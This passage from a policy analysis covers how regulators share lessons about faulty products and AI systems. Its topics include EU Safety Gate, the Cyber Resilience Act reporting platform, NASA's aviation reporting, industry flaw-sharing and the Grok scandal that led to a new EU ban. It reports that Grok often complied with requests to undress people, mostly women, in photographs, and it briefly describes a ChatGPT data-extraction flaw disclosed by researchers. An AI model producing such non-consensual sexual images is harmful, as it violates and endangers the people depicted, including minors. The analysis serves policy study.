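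The alerts also show how widely authorities can use one shared finding. Cosmetics accounted for 36% of the alerts, and almost eight in ten of those concerned BMCHA, a banned fragrance that can harm the reproductive system. Roughly 1,300 alerts therefore came from one known hazard that a laboratory can test for. Similarly, once one authority had published the paired test for career gaps, the others could run it on every hiring tool they know of.

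Products can remain on sale online after an alert. In 2025 the Commission's automated search tool scanned 1.6 million websites and found more than 20,800 offers of products that Safety Gate already listed. Sellers also make products hard to trace by omitting required details, such as a responsible person in the EU. In a check of nearly 1,700 online listings, 42% lacked required details, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026).

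A hosted AI system would be easier to trace, since it has one seller and a list of customers, but harder to identify in an alert. A photograph and a batch number are no use for a tool that changes every month, so the alert would have to give the version and the dates. The Commission describes Safety Gate as covering risks to health, safety, the environment, energy and property, so a discriminatory hiring tool would not clearly be covered. Information about it would more likely spread through the notices that accompany a national ban under Article 79.

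### The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting platform

A newer system lets companies report once and sends the information onwards automatically. Manufacturers use it for the reports of exploited security flaws that the Cyber Resilience Act has required since September 2026, and for reports of severe security incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the platform. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes the steps:

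1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event, and a fuller notice within 72 hours.
2. The notice goes to one national response team, normally in the country of the manufacturer's main EU establishment, and in most cases to ENISA at the same moment.
3. The national team forwards it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available.
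4. The manufacturer sends a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notice.

While the law was being negotiated, security experts objected that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract spies and criminals. The final text partly addresses this objection. Authorities may delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), and in those cases ENISA itself may at first see only part of the report.

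The platform is too new to have a useful record. Its first version has no automatic interface, so staff have to type each notice into a web form, and a company that picks the wrong national team may have to submit the notice again. Voluntary reports, including reports of near misses, will come in a later phase. Automatic forwarding would be the most useful feature to copy for AI. A report from Ireland on the CV screener would then reach France without anyone at the AI Office having to send it.

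### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same terrain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, started a programme in 1975 for reporting dangerous events. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports the next year. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions, then remove the identifying details and put the report in a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they also alert the FAA or others who can correct it. The programme offers pilots who report some protection from penalties,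 but this does not cover accidents or crimes.

NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports since 1976 and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. But regulators can have plenty of information and still fail to act, as when the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

Creating a place to send reports would not be enough to make this arrangement work for AI, because engineers have less reason to report than pilots do. Pilots can die if a hazard persists, and the waiver protects their careers. The CV company's engineers aren't harmed by the bias, and any fine would fall on the company. Engineers also can't describe a fault in much detail without revealing which product has it, because few companies build such tools. A neutral body could still collect reports from employers and providers and publish the pattern, for example that several tools had penalised career gaps,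 without naming the tools.

### Why AI developers hold information back

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its member firms had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum concentrates on public safety and national security, so hiring bias would probably fall outside it. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether members share their most serious flaws or only those that are easy to admit.

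One reason companies stay silent about a flaw is that telling rivals creates evidence that they knew about it, which a victim could use against them in court. Aviation handles this by removing names from reports and limiting punishment. An AI law could similarly bar the use of a shared report as evidence against the company that sent it, while leaving victims free to prove the same facts from logs and tests.

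Rivalry is harder to overcome. Suppose six developers each find ten serious flaws a year. Telling the others about a flaw costs the finder €100,000 in lost advantage. Each flaw has a 60% chance of also affecting any given rival, which then saves €50,000 by learning of it. If all six share everything, each one gains

5 × 10 × 0.6 × €50,000 = €1.5 million

and gives up 10 × €100,000 = €1 million. Everyone is better off, but a developer that reads the others' reports and sends none keeps the whole €1.5 million. A leading developer that finds 30 flaws would give up €3 million for the same benefit. Making access depend on contributions deals with the free rider but not with the leader, who would rather leave. Since the calculation also omits the harm that sharing spares the public, there is a reasonable case for a legal duty to share the most serious flaws. Competition law complicates voluntary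 exchanges too, because rivals may not use safety meetings to discuss prices or release plans. A neutral intermediary that passes on only the flaw reduces that risk.

Sharing details of a flaw may also show attackers how to exploit it, so software researchers usually warn the company privately and publish later. In July 2023, researchers discovered that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, eventually reproduced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing.

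That worked because the researchers knew whom to tell and the flaw concerned mainly one product. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that researchers who test general-purpose AI often lack a clear way to report flaws and protection from being sued or banned. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies that give legal protection to researchers who act in good faith, and a coordination centre that sends each report to every company it may affect. Of these, the centre matters most for competitors, because methods that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. The centre would still depend on outsiders finding the flaw, and few outsiders can test the CV tool on the data of 300 employers.

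Shared reports are also of limited use if each describes a fault differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but none has been applied to all its records. In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory. The framework gives authorities in different countries a shared minimum, but its use is voluntary. It also builds on a definition that requires actual harm, so it has no obvious place for a flaw that a researcher finds before it harms anyone.

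### What a lesson can change

The quickest change is to the provider's own risk file. Article 9 requires the provider to keep its risk management up to date using data from its post-market monitoring. After finding the career-gap bias, the company should add it as a known risk and test each new version for it. The company can do this within days because it needs nobody's permission. But the article refers to the provider's own monitoring data, so a competitor that hasn't heard of the fault won't add it to its own file.

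If a notified body certified the system, Article 44 also requires it to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate when it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. The body must first learn of the fault, which the notified body in the PIP scandal failed to do for years. The AI Act helps by requiring an authority that orders a correction to inform the notified body. None of this affects the CV tool, because it has no certificate from a notified body.

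The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list under Article 7, but only within the eight areas that Annex III already covers. One criterion is whether a use has already caused harm, and reports to authorities can count as evidence. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Software that ranks would-be tenants could arguably be added, since one area is access to essential private services. An AI companion that encourages self-harm fits none of the eight areas, so listing it would require a new law even if people reported many deaths.

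The Commission must also review the list of prohibited practices every year, but only Parliament and the Council can add to it. They first did so in 2026.

### From Grok to a new prohibition

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can use on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it in public posts to undress people, mostly women, in photographs, and it often complied.

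| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Sexualised images made with Grok spread on X |
| 8 January 2026 | The Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will stop editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
| 22 January | The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, publishes an estimate of the number of images |
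| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation of X under the DSA |
| 16 and 29 June | Parliament and then the Council approve the Omnibus, with a new prohibition |
| 27 July | The Omnibus comes into force |
| 2 December | The prohibition applies |

According to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), the campaign group estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, or more than two a second, and that thousands of them appeared to show minors. The group extrapolated from a sample, so only the order of magnitude is certain.

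The European Commission first used existing law. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, identifies Articles 34 and 35 of the Act as the basis. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). But Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and many "nudification" apps are small websites.

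The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, and its draft contained no such ban. Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations. The change would almost certainly have taken longer if a bill had not already been under way.

The European Union's new rules prohibit supplying or using an AI system to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. They also prohibit AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system intended to make such material. They also may not sell a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct observed or reported misuse. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the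 purpose of making such material.

Because the ban includes a duty to correct reported misuse, an image generator with good safeguards in December could become illegal in March if users find a way around them and the provider ignores the reports. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, so a company that hosts its generator probably has to do more than one that has released the weights.

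The ban also doesn't cover all the images that caused the outcry. The campaign group counted pictures of people in underwear and swimwear as sexualised, and many users had asked Grok to put people in bikinis. According to a recital, the ban on non-consensual intimate images excludes partially nude depictions that do not reveal intimate parts. An app that puts a colleague in a bikini without her consent may therefore still be lawful under the AI Act, although it could break data-protection or criminal law. The narrow definition protects swimwear shops that let customers try on clothes virtually, but requiring consent would have protected them too.

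The EU ban on AI nudification tools has started unevenly. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they knew its final interpretation. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, shortly before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The lack of national enforcement frameworks matters little for Grok, which the AI Office supervises because it is part of a very large platform, but more for the small apps that only national authorities can pursue.

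The ban came eleven months after the scandal, which is fast for EU legislation, but years after the first warnings. In 2019, an app called DeepNude turned photographs of women into fake nudes. In September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that classmates had used an app to make fake nude pictures of them. The Act, adopted in 2024, required labels on such images but did not prohibit the apps.

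The AI Act's monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems did not apply to Grok, so they contributed nothing to the change. Journalists, campaigners and victims supplied the evidence, which anyone could see on X. X also introduced its own restrictions more than ten months before the ban. A hiring tool that rejects women with career gaps would not produce images that anyone could see, so it would probably not attract the same pressure.

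### The delay in AI standards

The same Omnibus that added the ban postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were not ready. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standardisation organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025.

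A standard has to tell engineers how to measure things, while a ban only has to define what is not allowed. For the CV tool, a standard would have to specify which groups to compare, how large a difference is acceptable and how many applicants the test needs. Technical committees have much more experience with physical properties, such as the strength of lift cables, and national delegations with different views on discrimination have to agree on the answers. The standard should also work for exam grading and credit scoring.

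Future lessons will have to pass through the same process. A European standard often takes about three years to write, and the Commission must then check it and publish its reference. If an authority proved the career-gap bias in March 2028 and work on a revision began at once, the new test might enter the standard in 2031. Some of that time goes to useful scrutiny, since a bad test would spread to every provider that follows the standard. Common specifications from the Commission could be quicker, but the European Union said in the Omnibus that these were late too.

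Delay benefits some companies, because systems that reach the market before the duties begin can stay exempt until their design changes significantly. This incentive is a problem even if nobody is deliberately slowing work on the standards. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final date by which they would start regardless. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, which let companies plan and prevent anyone from postponing the duties by finishing a standard late. The legislature could still move the dates again.

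Supporters of the postponement can fairly argue that small companies would otherwise have spent money guessing what "appropriate" accuracy meant. This is a good reason to delay the technical requirements, but a weaker one to delay monitoring and incident reporting. A provider does not need an accuracy standard to tell an authority that a patient died after its system ranked an emergency call too low. The legislature could have started the classification rules and these two duties in August 2026 and delayed the rest. The committees writing the first standards for high-risk AI would then have had more than a year of incident reports to work from before the technical requirements began.
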